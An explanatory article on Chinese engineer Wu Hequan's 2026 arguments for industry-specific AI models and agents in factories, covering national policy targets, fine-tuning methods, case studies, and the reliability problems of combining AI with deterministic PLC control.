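# Wu Hequan on Industry-Specific AI Models and Industrial Deployment in China

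## Wu Hequan and China's industrial AI policy

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨, born 1943) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who speaks often on how China should use artificial intelligence. In 2026 he argued that the large language models behind chatbots struggle with industrial work. He wants factories to combine AI agents with models and records specific to their trade, introduce them step by step, and leave final decisions to people. He made most of these points in an interview on AI agents, published in English in March, and in a speech to the Industrial Internet Conference on 30 June.

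Wu has spent his career in networks. He graduated in Wuhan in 1964 and then researched transmission equipment, which combined many calls and data streams on one line and, later, on one optical fibre. Around the turn of the century he was vice-president and chief engineer of the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology, according to the World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Wu Hequan*. He was also vice-president of Datang Telecom Group, a state-owned equipment maker. He joined the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 1999 and was one of its vice-presidents from 2002 to 2010. He also headed the Internet Society of China, an industry association. A biographical note beside Wu and Han (2020), *从防治新冠病毒流行病实践中获取教益*, in a journal of the national science association, confirms his optical work and Internet Society post. It also lists him as an adviser to China Information Communication Technologies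 Group, which makes network equipment. That role is relevant to his recommendation that factories connect more of their machines.

According to China Daily's *Individual Recipient of the 2024 World Internet Conference Distinguished Contribution Award* (2025), Wu led major 3G, 4G and 5G projects and served for many years in the International Telecommunication Union study groups that develop technical standards. People who build telephone networks learn to want compatible equipment from rival makers and uninterrupted service, and both concerns reappear in the June speech. Cheng (2026), in *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2026年产业正式迈入智能体工业互联网新阶段*, reported that Wu named three obstacles: too little computing power in the controllers beside the machines, no common standard for agents from different vendors, and a conflict between the determinism of industrial control and the randomness of AI reasoning.

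### The basic terms, in one dye works

A yarn-dyeing factory illustrates these terms. In Hubei province, the state telecoms operator China Unicom has put AI agents into a project with the textile firm Fuchun. Yicai's *5G+工业互联网* (2026), a report from an industry conference in Wuhan in November, says production efficiency rose 20%, order lead times fell 40%, and overall equipment effectiveness (roughly, the share of planned time in which machines turn out good product at full speed) rose from 75% to 90%. Unicom built the system and presented it at the conference, so these are a vendor's figures. The example is Unicom's, not Wu's, and the details of dyeing below are general illustration.

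In this kind of dye works, a programmable logic controller (PLC) runs each dyeing machine. A PLC is a rugged computer that repeats a short cycle many times a second. In each cycle, it reads the temperature and liquid-level sensors, runs its program on those readings, and sets the valves and pumps. Because the same readings in the same state produce the same action, engineers can test the program before any yarn goes in.

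The industrial internet is the networks and platforms that connect those machines with each other and with production lines, software and firms. It lets a planner in the office see that one vat is running late and move the next order to another. In the June speech, which ITBear's *邬贺铨：智能体融入工业互联网，发展脉络、机遇挑战与应对全解析* (2026) summarises, Wu divided its history into four stages. From the 1970s to 2005, factories had closed control networks, and one production line could not exchange data with the next. Between 2006 and 2015, firms adopted Ethernet and internet protocols but mostly used them to collect data. In the decade to 2025, they added cloud platforms, 5G and digital twins (running computer copies of a plant), but people still had to do most of the coordination across a site. Wu dates the fourth stage, that of industrial agents, from 2026, the year of the speech, and said it had only just begun.

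A general model, also called a foundation model, is a large AI model trained on broad data for many tasks. It can probably give a decent textbook answer on how to dye cotton, but it lacks local knowledge, such as which vat runs slightly hot or what the senior dyer does when the water is hard. An industry model, also called a vertical model, is a large model built or adapted for one sector, in this case by training on dyeing recipes, machine logs and laboratory results from textile firms. Below the industry model, there can also be a small model for an individual company. Zhu Minghao, who directs a research centre on high-end manufacturing at Beijing Jiaotong University, describes this combination of three models in the Economic Information Daily's *经济运行稳中提质 新赛道加速培育* (2026).

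Much of the knowledge that these lower layers need has never been written down. Xiao Zhe, co-founder of the factory-software firm Black Lake, told the Wuhan conference that process experience often exists only in the heads of veteran workers, and that a general model applied directly to a factory easily makes wrong decisions. Xiao has a commercial interest in this view because Black Lake sells an alternative. At the dye works, Unicom's engineers put the dyers' experience into an industrial knowledge graph, a structured record of equipment, processes and faults and how they relate.

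Hallucination is model output that is plausible but false. Dyers commonly fix reactive dyes on cotton at around 60°C and dye polyester at around 130°C. A model that gave the polyester temperature in an otherwise fluent recipe for cotton yarn would be hallucinating, and a reader without training in dyeing would have no way to tell. Wu (2026), in *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence*, attributes hallucination to the fact that language models compute the most probable output without any real perception or understanding of the physical world. Pan Yunhe, a former executive vice-president of the same academy, gave a similar explanation about five months earlier, in September 2025, and shares Wu's interest in specialised models. GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe, former Executive Vice President of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2025) reports that he attributed hallucinations to guesses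 driven by statistical probability and said that specialised large models were becoming more important.

An AI agent is a system built on a model that plans steps, uses tools and acts towards a goal. Mi (2026), in *Deploying AI in the physical world poses new challenges, expert says*, contrasts agents, which are "actors", with ordinary language models, which mainly hold conversations. At the dye works, a manager might give an agent a rush order. The agent would look up the recipe in the knowledge graph, check which vats are free, redraw the schedule and, if the works allowed it, send new settings towards the PLCs. Wu says that agents, unlike a bare language model, build up a memory from repeated practice and can call on outside databases and other models. He thinks this makes them more accurate on single tasks.

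Somebody may still catch a false temperature from a chatbot, but an agent with permission to send settings to the controllers would spoil a batch by acting on it, and in a steelworks or chemical plant it could cause an accident. This is why Wu, in the same interview where he recommends agents, also asks for permission limits, audit records and human approval.

### The government's targets and its rule for agents

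Wu speaks in a country whose government has already decided to put large models into factories. The main document is MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies formulated on 25 December 2025 and which went online on 7 January 2026. In Chinese administration "opinions" of this kind are instructions to lower levels of government and signals to firms. These set the following goals for 2027:

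- three to five general models in deep use in manufacturing
- industry models that between them cover every sector
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical application scenarios in wide use

The departments also want two or three firms with global influence over their part of the industry, and 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy. Most of these targets are numbers of things to make or select, and none covers defects, downtime or accidents, so officials could meet them all without anyone knowing whether factories run better.

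The later part of the text is closer to an engineer's concerns. The departments ask for models that meet manufacturing's requirements for real-time response, reliability and safety. They want small models for narrow industrial settings alongside the large ones, and open protocols so agents can work together. They propose graded management of agents, with registration, identity checks and access control. They also suggest that local governments issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" to subsidize firms' costs.

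The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for general large models and industry-specific models to develop in step, according to *大模型练好“通用能力”学深“专业课”走进千行百业 将技术优势转化为产业发展新动能* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's website, CCTV.com. The report compares a general model to a pupil who can chat about every subject but still has to take specialist courses before going to work in a factory or a hospital. This wording ranks neither kind of model above the other, so the policy supports both the industry models Wu argues for and the work of laboratories that build only general ones.

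At a press conference on 20 October 2026, the industry ministry said it would support firms in building industrial datasets, vertical models and other specialised industrial models, according to Sun (2026), in *加快发展新一代智能制造 工信部明确四方面重点举措*. It named production scheduling, the tuning of process settings, defect detection and equipment maintenance as the first areas for agents. It wants firms to develop and test agents prudently in these areas, and it will promote them one by one, as each matures. The ministry's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said at the same event that new measures on intelligent manufacturing were being drafted, according to Cui (2026), in *前三季度数据显示：工业经济稳中提质 发展动能向新向优*.

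The ministry said that day that Chinese industry had more than 1,000 application scenarios across 20 industries, including steel, cars and pharmaceuticals, according to *工信部：前三季度工业和信息化高质量发展取得积极成效* (2026), a post from its news account, Gongxin Weibao. It had also selected and promoted more than 100 industrial agents that embody the experience of veteran workers. With some fourteen months left, the number of scenarios was about twice the January goal, and the number of agents about a tenth of theirs. The comparison is loose because the goal was for "typical" scenarios in wide use, not just ones that exist somewhere, and the ministry may have applied different standards to agents in the goal and in the count.

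Still, the target of 1,000 agents by 2027 is hard to reconcile with a rule of one at a time, which favors waiting until each agent is mature. The ministry can meet both only if a great many agents mature in parallel. Otherwise, it will have to miss the target or loosen its standard for "mature", and the October statement sets no test of maturity that an outsider could check. The November news from Wuhan suggests that waiting is more realistic for now. Yicai found that agents had completed pilots in waterworks, dyeing and some discrete manufacturing (the assembly of separate items, such as machine parts), but were not yet in general use.

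### What an academician's advice is

The Chinese Academy of Engineering is a state institution that advises on engineering and technology. Its members hold the highly prestigious title of "academician", and the state asks them for formal advice. According to his World Economic Forum profile, Wu has been vice-director of the Advisory Committee for State Informatization and has led the expert committee of China's next-generation internet project. When he speaks at a conference, however, he gives his own expert opinion, which binds nobody. The same is true of his March interview, which first appeared in the China Economic Times. China Daily ran excerpts with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. The academy reposted them among its press coverage, but that does not make them the academy's position.

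Other academicians' advice does not contradict Wu's, but it suggests different first priorities for government spending. The mathematician E Weinan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told an industry fair on 12 October that the core of deploying industrial AI is infrastructure, meaning industrial software, simulation and data on how work gets done, according to Yicai's *鄂维南：工业AI落地，基础设施建设是核心* (2026). Chen Xuedong, a member of Wu's academy, told the Wuhan conference that the biggest shortage for AI in robots is training data. About 500,000 hours exist online, he said, and the industry estimates that it needs more than 10 million.

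Wu's recommendations and government policy agree on some points, but this does not show that he influenced the policy. He called for a gradual rollout of agents in June, and the ministry announced its one-by-one rule in October. In March he asked for communication protocols and interface standards between agents, and in June the government issued seven national standards on how agents identify, find and communicate with one another. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, reports that the ministry had brought in more than 70 firms, universities and institutes and over a hundred experts to draft the standards, and does not mention Wu. The departments had already asked for open agent protocols in the opinions of December 2025, more than two months before Wu's interview was published in English, so he may as easily have been endorsing the policy on protocols as shaping it.

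## The case for industry models and deployment

Wu gave the two halves of his case for industrial AI on separate occasions: most of the diagnosis in the March interview and most of the remedy in the June speech. In March, Wu made three claims that can serve as premises:

- Language models compute probable output without understanding the physical world.
- They hallucinate, and they struggle with practical assignments in real industrial settings.
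- AI agents make up for these weaknesses with memory and outside tools.

Cheng reports two more from June:

- Agents, industry models and industrial knowledge graphs can together run closed loops across machines and production lines, so that a production system learns and adapts by itself. (A closed loop acts, measures the result and corrects its next action without waiting for a person.)
- China has largely finished laying out the infrastructure of its industrial internet.

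Wu concludes that Chinese industry's main task now is to combine AI closely with production, deploy it at scale in specific settings, and cooperate along the supply chain.

Wu also described how factories would get these systems. He traced three generations of industrial internet platforms and said the new stage would rely mainly on Agent as a Service (AaaS), in which firms get AI agents through a shared platform. The platform would link machines, the edge computers beside them and the cloud. A small dye works could then rent a scheduling agent instead of hiring people to build one. Eight ministries have since taken up the same idea in a plan issued on 22 October, which promotes both "model as a service" and "agent as a service", according to China.com's *八部门：加强产业基础领域通用大模型和行业大模型研发布局* (2026).

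The premise about infrastructure covers only the industrial internet, meaning networks and platforms. In October, E Weinan listed industrial software, simulation cases and data on how work gets done among the things industrial AI needs. Yicai reports that he described much of this as still to be built.

A larger gap is that the case for industry models assumes a general model with the same tools and documents would do worse, which neither the published interview nor Cheng's report states. Wu did not mention industry models in the interview. In June he named them as one of three components, but Cheng's report gives no reason why an agent needs an industry model rather than a general one. The March premises support giving a model tools and a memory, but they do not show that the model itself should be specialised. The diagnosis also applies to industry models, since many of them are language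 models with some further training.

Neither text ranks industry models above general ones or calls for less work on general models. Both date from 2026, so they do not show Wu's position between 2023 and 2025, when Chinese firms released hundreds of large models and argued about which kind the country needed.

Others did take sides. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, said in 2023 that repeatedly building foundation models was a huge waste, according to Fortune China's *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费* (2023). He wanted a million AI applications and saw no need for a hundred large models. Baidu had released a new version of its own foundation model the month before, so it stood to gain if rivals took his advice. According to GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025), Pan, the former vice-president of Wu's academy, thinks it may be more natural to perfect specialised models first and then train them together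 into a general one, as people become specialists before they become generalists. Developers of industry models mostly start with a general model and specialise it.

### How developers make an industry model

Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and a member of Wu's academy, divides the work on a large model into five stages, according to China Daily's *Experts* (2024): collecting data, cleaning it, training the model, fine-tuning it, and putting it to use. The first three stages produce a general model. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more specific body of data, adapts it to a sector. Zheng gives the example of a general model trained on too little hospital data. A round of training on hospital data prepares it for medicine, and another on ultrasound data prepares it for ultrasound.

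Adapting a model takes far less time and computing power than making one. An Xiaopeng, an executive member of the China Informatization 100 forum, told China Electronics News (2024) that building a foundation model takes months on thousands or even ten thousand chips, while building an industry model on top of it takes days or weeks on tens or hundreds.

Suitable sector data is often hard to obtain. A machine log records that the operator opened a valve at 14:05, but not why. At Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2023, Sun Yuanhao, founder of the software firm Transwarp, said that AI most lacked data on how people interpret events and solve problems. He said the field needed tools for writing such methods down in ordinary language, according to a report in the newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (Zhang and Xu, 2023).

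Suppose a plant has collected fault descriptions, *x*, and the answers its best engineers gave, *y*. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights θ, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce

−log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ),

a quantity that is small when the model gives the engineer's answer a high probability. The model is still computing probable outputs, as in Wu's diagnosis, but the probabilities now reflect the plant's experience.

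Developers can adapt a large model to an industry without changing every weight. Gao, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *面向数智商务的大模型垂域化关键技术研究*, include "parameter-efficient" methods in their review of ways to fit large models to a business sector. One common such method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. The addition is the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

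In retrieval, software searches the plant's manuals and records when someone asks a question, then gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. This requires no training and suits facts that change, such as which machine is out of service this week. An industrial knowledge graph adds explicit links, such as which pump feeds which vat or which alarm often follows a worn seal. Software can follow these links from an alarm to its possible causes, or reject a proposed repair to a part that the machine does not have.

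The model also needs other programs for tasks it does badly. Lian Shiguo, an AI specialist at China Unicom, told China Electronics News that a large model might recognise things correctly 90% of the time across more than 1,000 functions and still fall well short of the 99% that some industrial uses require. On 10,000 parts, 90% accuracy means 1,000 mistakes, while 99% means 100. Lian proposes both custom training and teaching the large model to use existing process software and small models.

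E Weinan recommends another such tool, a simulator called an industrial "world model". It takes the present state of a plant and a proposed action and predicts the next state, so an agent can test a change before making it. Yicai reports early results from similar work on patrols, flow control and corrosion protection at China's national oil and gas pipeline company. The systems still miss some faults, handle complex boundary conditions badly and lose accuracy when they predict far ahead.

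The last step is testing on site. A cautious plant would run the model for some weeks while operators ran the machines as usual, then compare the model's recommendations with what the operators did.

Of these steps, only the further training specialises the model itself. A plant can attach retrieval, a knowledge graph, a simulator and small models to a general model just as well, which is why the missing premise in Wu's argument matters.

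### A steel furnace and a dishwasher factory

Baosteel's "AI furnace chief" illustrates the value of sector data. The inside of a steelmaking furnace is too hot to inspect directly, and its reactions are complicated. The human furnace chief judged its condition largely from experience, which made the work dangerous and the results uneven. CCTV.com reports that Baosteel used several decades of data to train a system that estimates the state inside the furnace in real time, diagnoses problems and adjusts the operating settings automatically. Baosteel is also gradually moving workers away from the heat.

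CCTV.com gives no measured results for the system, such as the share of batches that reached the right temperature and carbon content on the first attempt before and after its introduction. Its report presents the furnace chief as a large model in use but does not describe the model's design. A system that learns from temperatures and gas readings may have little in common with a chatbot trained on steelmaking manuals. If so, the case supports training on a plant's own data but does not show that a steelworks needs its own language model.

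China's telecoms operators sell industry models to other sectors, and GSMA's *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases* (2025) collects examples from manufacturing, health care and public services. China Unicom worked with an appliance maker to develop a home-appliance model, part of its Yuanjing family. The model examines video of a dishwasher production line and helps inspectors spot assembly errors. China Electronics News's *2025年值得期待的10个工业大模型* (2025) credits it with a 50% rise in quality but does not define quality.

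A more useful number comes from Midea's dishwasher plant in Foshan, which is probably the same factory. Its general manager, Liu Yulong, told China Electronics News in 2024 that the share of work passing inspection the first time had risen from about 35% to nearly 90%. The gain is large even if other changes at the plant contributed. But Liu credited the cameras along the line, and machine vision is one of the older uses of AI in factories. Nobody has reported what a good general model would have achieved with the same video.

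Telecoms firms also build models to run their own networks. Zheng, Wang and Fan (2025), in *ZTE's Nebula Telecom Large Model*, present one such product as a step towards networks that largely manage themselves. A wider review, *通信大模型:技术进展与案例研究* (2025), describes the three state operators' models as having great potential, but lists real-time processing and robustness among the remaining problems. Both matter at least as much in a factory.

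### Could a general model do the work?

Tang Daosheng, the head of Tencent's cloud and industry business, said at the Shanghai conference in 2023 that a general model could solve 70% to 80% of the problems across 100 scenarios but might not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them. Zhang and Xu also report a blunter version, in which the remaining 20% of problems easily produce errors and cause confusion. Tang advised companies to start from an industry model and build their own models on it. Most of the other speakers that day also cared more about practical uses than about pursuing general AI.

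Tang cited no test to support the percentages, and Tencent had a commercial interest in the claim because it was about to sell a service that would quickly build custom models for clients. His mid-2023 figures are also a poor guide to the general models of late 2026. His point about averages holds up better, because a factory that buys a model for one job gains little from its high score across a hundred jobs if it fails at the one the factory needs.

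An Xiaopeng argued in 2024 that people who think this way have misunderstood what is new. He saw generality as the essence of large models. He compared the foundation model to the digit 1 and industry models to the zeros after it, which multiply its value but are worth nothing without it. In his example of a drone inspecting power lines, an older, specialised system would report only that a pin was "non-standard". A large model could report that three of the ten bolts on a fitting had faulty pins, one missing, one not fully inserted and one damaged, and recommend a repair. He expected foundation models, as they improved, to far outperform older AI on cost, quality and efficiency.

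An was criticizing the older, single-purpose kind of AI. He did not object to industry models built on a strong general one, and he and Tang agree on that. They disagree about custom work. An thought that models tailored to one company and run on its own computers were expensive and inefficient, would lock firms into narrow niches, and would split the Chinese market into isolated parts. He wanted firms to use the public cloud instead. The published version of a later speech, *Software Industry Boom Serves as a Barometer for the Outbreak of AI* (2025), lists him as a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, which sells public cloud services.

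China Unicom's practice suggests a compromise. Lian described an inspection tool that engineers developed on bottled cooking oil and liquid medicine and could then quickly adapt to liquid cosmetics. AaaS could spread such tools in the same way, so Wu's platform partly addresses An's worry about fragmentation.

In a hypothetical case, a general model could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, using specialised biology models to help it choose among candidates. A laboratory would then test the designs.

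An could fairly cite a success there as evidence for generality. But it would fit the remedy Wu proposed in March equally well, because the general model would be using specialised models as tools and could learn from the laboratory's results.

Steelmaking differs from protein design in two ways that favour specialised models. First, a general model can learn from the large collections of protein sequences and structures that biologists have published, but Baosteel's furnace records are proprietary. Second, a laboratory can discard failed designs, even if most of them fail, while a furnace controller that failed most of the time would be useless. Retrieval can give a general model a manual or last week's fault reports, but it is poorly suited to decades of sensor readings, so training a model on them makes more sense. By 2023, Huawei had similarly trained a model on decades of meteorological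 data, and it could forecast a week of global weather in seconds.

The need for a separate industry *language* model is less clear. Firms give industry models some jobs that general models already do well. China Daily's *5G-A bridge to new telecom, industry era* (2025) praises the Guangming power-sector model for fixing code reviews that staff had found "unclear, unmanageable, and unfinishable", but general models routinely review code too. Such a product may still be worth having if it is cheaper, or if it runs on the company's own machines and keeps the code private. Its accuracy advantage will probably shrink as general models improve. Specialised models of physical processes should stay useful for longer, as tools for a general model to call. The Tencent Research Institute expected in *工业大模型应用报告* (2024) that large and small models would coexist in industry for a long time.

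### Zheng Weimin's case for applications

Zheng makes a similar argument about China's position in the world. At a forum in Beijing in December 2024, he described the spread of "large models+", his term for general models adapted to industries such as finance, health care, cars and intelligent manufacturing. China Daily reported that experts believed China had started late on large models but could overtake the United States in this field. Earlier that year, in *从基础智能到通用智能* (2024), Miao, Wang, Yang and colleagues had listed specialised domain models among the ways for China to catch up in generative AI.

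China has many factories where it can try things out, and a country can gain a lot from a technology that others invented. But if An is right about the 1 and the zeros, applications are limited by the foundation model they are built on, and a country that neglected foundation models would fall behind in applications too. This risk is smaller for Chinese firms than it was in 2024. CCTV.com reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese system, became the world's largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and adapt) in 2026, and that downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion. Size and downloads are rough measures of quality, but a Chinese steelworks can now choose among several domestic models to build on. Zheng also wanted China to work on more than applications, and called it crucial to build a high-performance computing system from domestic AI chips.

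## Reliability requirements in factory control

In June, Wu named three bottlenecks in making even a well-trained industry model work with machines: scarce computing power, the lack of a common standard for agents, and the conflict between deterministic control and random AI inference (the process by which a trained model produces an output). Cheng describes all three as core tasks for the supply chain during the current five-year plan. According to ITBear's fuller account, Wu said the conflict between control and AI had no effective solution yet.

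### Computing power and common standards

A rough calculation, not Wu's, shows the size of the computing problem. A language model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, while PLC makers commonly measure working memory in megabytes. An industrial computer may have enough memory but still be too slow, because a model of this kind normally reads all its weights to produce each word or part of a word. Reading them at 100 gigabytes a second takes 35 milliseconds, long enough for a controller that repeats its program every 10 milliseconds to finish three cycles. A tiny model that monitors one motor's vibration may well fit within these limits.

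Larger models therefore have to run further from the machine. The China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state research body, divides factory computing into three levels: smart controllers and sensors, edge servers for a workshop, and the cloud. Each step away from the machine brings more computing power but adds another network with its own delays. According to ITBear, one of Wu's remedies is to move PLC functions to the cloud, which would ease the shortage of computing power but make timely control harder.

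Zhang (2026) reports in *从“连得上”到“会思考”2026中国5G+工业互联网大会观察* that Ma Pu, a spokesman for the industrial technology firm Kyland, wants a network with timing guaranteed to the nanosecond for agents that coordinate many machines. A 10-millisecond cycle lasts 10 million nanoseconds. Some robots need much tighter timing than a dye vat, but Kyland sells industrial networks, so a buyer could reasonably ask which tasks need nanosecond precision.

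China has moved fastest on one bottleneck, the lack of a common standard. In June, the government issued seven national standards that cover, among other things, how an agent describes its abilities and calls on tools. Officials have also given identity codes to more than 2,000 agents in key industries, according to CCTV News's *给“AI”发身份证* (2026). The standards are guidance and apply to agents in general, not specifically to factory control.

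Two agents can follow the same message format and still misunderstand each other. One might send "60" as a vat's current temperature, and the other might read it as the target. According to ITBear, Wu similarly warned that agents may misread industrial processes and specialist terms. A message format also does not determine what should happen when an energy-saving agent slows a pump that a production agent has just sped up.

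### One cycle of a PLC

The conflict over determinism is easier to see in a single cycle. Suppose a PLC is filling a dye vat and must close the water valve at 80% full. Every 10 milliseconds it does the following:

1. It copies the sensor readings into memory, so that the whole program works from one snapshot. The level is 79%.
2. It runs its logic on that snapshot. The rule is to close the valve at 80% or above, so the valve should stay open.
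3. It writes the result to its outputs, which hold the valve open.
4. It waits for the rest of the 10 milliseconds to pass, then starts again.

A timer called a watchdog runs alongside the control program. A cycle that takes too long is a fault even if its answer is correct, so the watchdog stops the program and the outputs go to a preset state, for example with the valve closed.

### What "deterministic" can mean

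People use "deterministic" for at least three requirements, and a controller must meet all of them. It must respond within a fixed time, give the same output whenever its inputs and stored state are the same, and give the correct output. If a programmer set a PLC to fill a vat to 90% instead of 80% by mistake, the PLC would meet the first two requirements but overfill the vat every time.

The reports of Wu's speech mix the requirements for determinism and real-time operation, although randomness and delay are separate problems with separate remedies. Cheng contrasts the determinism of control with AI's random inference. ITBear does the same in its passage on PLCs, but elsewhere it contrasts industry's need for *real-time* operation with AI's uncertainty.

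The randomness in a language model comes mostly from a step called sampling. The model gives each possible next word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

It then draws a word at random according to those probabilities. The "temperature", *T*, controls how random the draw is. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches one (unless there is a tie). Developers can also set the software to always pick the most likely word.

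That makes the model more repeatable, but its response time still varies because longer answers take longer to generate. The model can also still be wrong. Suppose it gives "close the valve" a probability of 60% and "leave it open" 40%. If the valve should close, always choosing the likelier command cuts the error rate from 40% under sampling to zero. If the valve should stay open, the same method raises the error rate from 60% to 100%.

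Even the gain in repeatability has limits. A server that handles several requests together may round its sums slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the model's output when two options score almost equally. Inputs in a plant also seldom repeat exactly. A vat may be at 60.1°C one day and 60.2°C the next, and a repeatable model may still respond quite differently to the two readings.

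Many industrial models do no sampling. An image classifier that inspects cloth will normally give the same photograph the same label, even if that label is wrong. If every supplier turned sampling off, the conflict Wu described would shrink slightly, but most of a plant manager's concerns would remain.

### How small error rates add up

A model that acts more often needs a lower error rate. To illustrate with figures that are not Wu's, a 10-millisecond control cycle runs 8.64 million times a day. A model that produced one output per cycle and got one in a million wrong would make about 8.6 errors a day.

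Many of those errors would do no harm, because a heavy valve hardly moves in 10 milliseconds and the next cycle could correct the error. The danger is that errors come in runs. If an unusual reading causes a wrong output and persists into the next cycle, a repeatable model will make the same mistake again.

If the same model instead chose a new target temperature once a minute, it would make 1,440 decisions a day, and one error per million decisions would come to about one every 694 days. This is a good reason to keep AI out of the fast cycle even where it could run fast enough.

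Agents also face compounding errors because they work in sequences of steps. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To reach 99% for the whole task, each step would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time. If a check after each step caught nine in ten errors and the agent could always correct them, the original task's success rate would rise to about 98%. However, some errors can't be corrected. An agent can redo a schedule, for example, but can't remove the dye from a batch of yarn.

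The calculation also assumes that every step is equally reliable, which may not hold. Li Peigen, another member of Wu's academy, said at a manufacturing forum in October that reasoning models do well on moderately complex tasks but can become systematically unstable on harder ones, according to Yicai's *工程院院士李培根* (2026). A plant that measured 99% reliability on routine orders could not count on the same figure when a pump failed during a rush order.

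### Model above, controller below

Engineers usually respond by giving the model a slower and less powerful role, in which it advises or sets targets that conventional control carries out within fixed limits. In the dye works, an agent might set a target of 140°C. The PLC's program could cap the target at 135°C, limit how fast the vat heats up, and return to the standard recipe if no valid instruction arrived for five minutes. A separate safety system, with its own sensor and shut-off valve, would cut the steam if the vat overheated anyway. Neither the agent nor a fault in the PLC should be able to disable that system.

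In *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, describes a hypothetical case at a petrochemical plant. A dispatcher asks for the operating plan that uses the least energy over the next four hours while keeping the product within specification. An agent draws up several candidate plans. A digital twin simulates the chemical reactions under each one, with variations in the raw material, and checks whether the plant would cross a safety boundary. Commands go to the PLCs and the plant's other control systems only after an engineer approves the best plan.

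Fuchun's dyeing agent is also largely advisory, according to its supplier. It relates more than 30 inputs, including the density and weight of the wound yarn, to dyeing results, and Zhang reports that it recommends machine settings as humidity and tension change. An executive at the Wuhan conference, who gave the same efficiency figures as those reported for Fuchun, said that the share of products passing inspection had risen from 96% to 98.5% over three years of digital upgrading. A 1.5% reject rate may be acceptable for sock yarn, but a pressure controller that was wrong that often could not stay in service.

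Such limits mainly prevent damage. If the right temperature is 60°C but the agent requests 80°C, and 80°C is within the limits, the PLC will accept it and the factory may lose the batch. Settings that are each within limits can also be dangerous together, which is why the whole plan is tested in the petrochemical example.

Wu's proposals are similar but much less specific. Cheng reports that he urged the supply chain not to compromise on the safe isolation of industrial control. ITBear adds that he suggested separating the control domain from the agent domain, with isolation in layers. Neither account specifies which commands may pass between the two or which device would check them. The temperature caps and independent shut-off described above are common engineering practice, not details of his plan. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "safe isolation" may refer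 to keeping intruders out of the control network as much as to containing an agent's mistakes.

Wu also expects agents to become part of the PLC and its connected equipment, turning the controller from a device that only carries out orders into what ITBear calls an "edge intelligent node". If the agent and the control program run on the same device, network isolation cannot separate them.

One possible solution is virtualisation, which divides a computer into compartments that behave like separate machines. *Security Enhancements for New-Generation PLC of the Industrial Internet* proposes real-time virtualisation for controllers, so that software for detecting and responding to anomalies can run beside the control program. Designers could similarly confine an agent to a compartment with a fixed share of processor time and memory. If the agent froze, the control program would still keep to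 its 10 milliseconds. The compartment would not stop a bad target that the agent sent through the permitted channel.

The problem was still unsolved in November, when Ma told Zhang that the central conflict in industrial AI is between the technology's uncertainty and industry's strict need for reliability, determinism and safety. He wants systems that automatically block dangerous actions and stop one fault from spreading along the production line. Kyland has an interest in selling such systems, but Ma's diagnosis is close to the one Wu gave in June.

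### Passing doubtful cases to a technician

Another approach is to have the model answer only when there are good grounds for confidence in its answer. In *Interpretable Verification Mechanism for Trustworthy Industrial Large Model in Intelligent Manufacturing*, published in the journal *Engineering*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a mechanism for spotting defects in images. It uses a Vision Transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into patches and processes them through a series of layers. During processing, the mechanism checks the probabilities the network assigns to each label. If they fall outside a confidence interval, processing stops early and the image goes to a technician.

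The researchers used cautious linear bounds to approximate the network's decision boundary, the dividing line between one label and another, rather than simply picking a cut-off such as 90%. This lets them prove that, within these bounds, the correct label keeps a higher probability than its rivals. They also trained the network on images with added random noise so that small disturbances would be less likely to change the answer.

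They tested the mechanism on two public datasets. On fabric, precision was 99.98% for normal samples and about 95% for defective ones. Precision is the share of samples with a given label that were labelled correctly, so about two in every 10,000 samples labelled normal were defective, and about one in 20 labelled defective were normal. On silicon wafers, precision was 99.21%, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 99.15%.

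These are strong results for inspection, but their value to a factory depends on the share of images sent to technicians, which the headline figures do not include. A system can appear very accurate if it sends every difficult image to a technician. The mechanism would save a great deal of labour if technicians checked 1% of images, and much less if they checked 40%.

The proof also covers only limited disturbances to an image, and a dirty lens or a new type of defect may go beyond them. The network labels images and does not write text or plan, so we can learn little from the study about hallucination in an agent. Handing doubtful cases to a technician also takes time. A conveyor can set a doubtful piece of cloth aside until someone looks at it, but a PLC has to send a signal to the valve in every cycle. Control systems therefore need a preset fallback in place of the technician, and engineers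 have to design one for each machine.

### Forecasting on the pipelines

The petrochemical example depends on the digital twin predicting the next four hours accurately. The pipeline systems E Weinan described in October are a warning, because they still miss faults and lose accuracy over long forecasts.

Long forecasts are hard because a world model uses each predicted state of the plant as the starting point for the next prediction, so errors can compound. For example, an error that grew by 1% at each step would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. Frequent new sensor readings help correct the forecast, so a plan that the agent revises every few minutes is safer than one it follows for four hours. An engineer who relies on a simulation to approve the longer plan may be approving a plan based on a wrong forecast.

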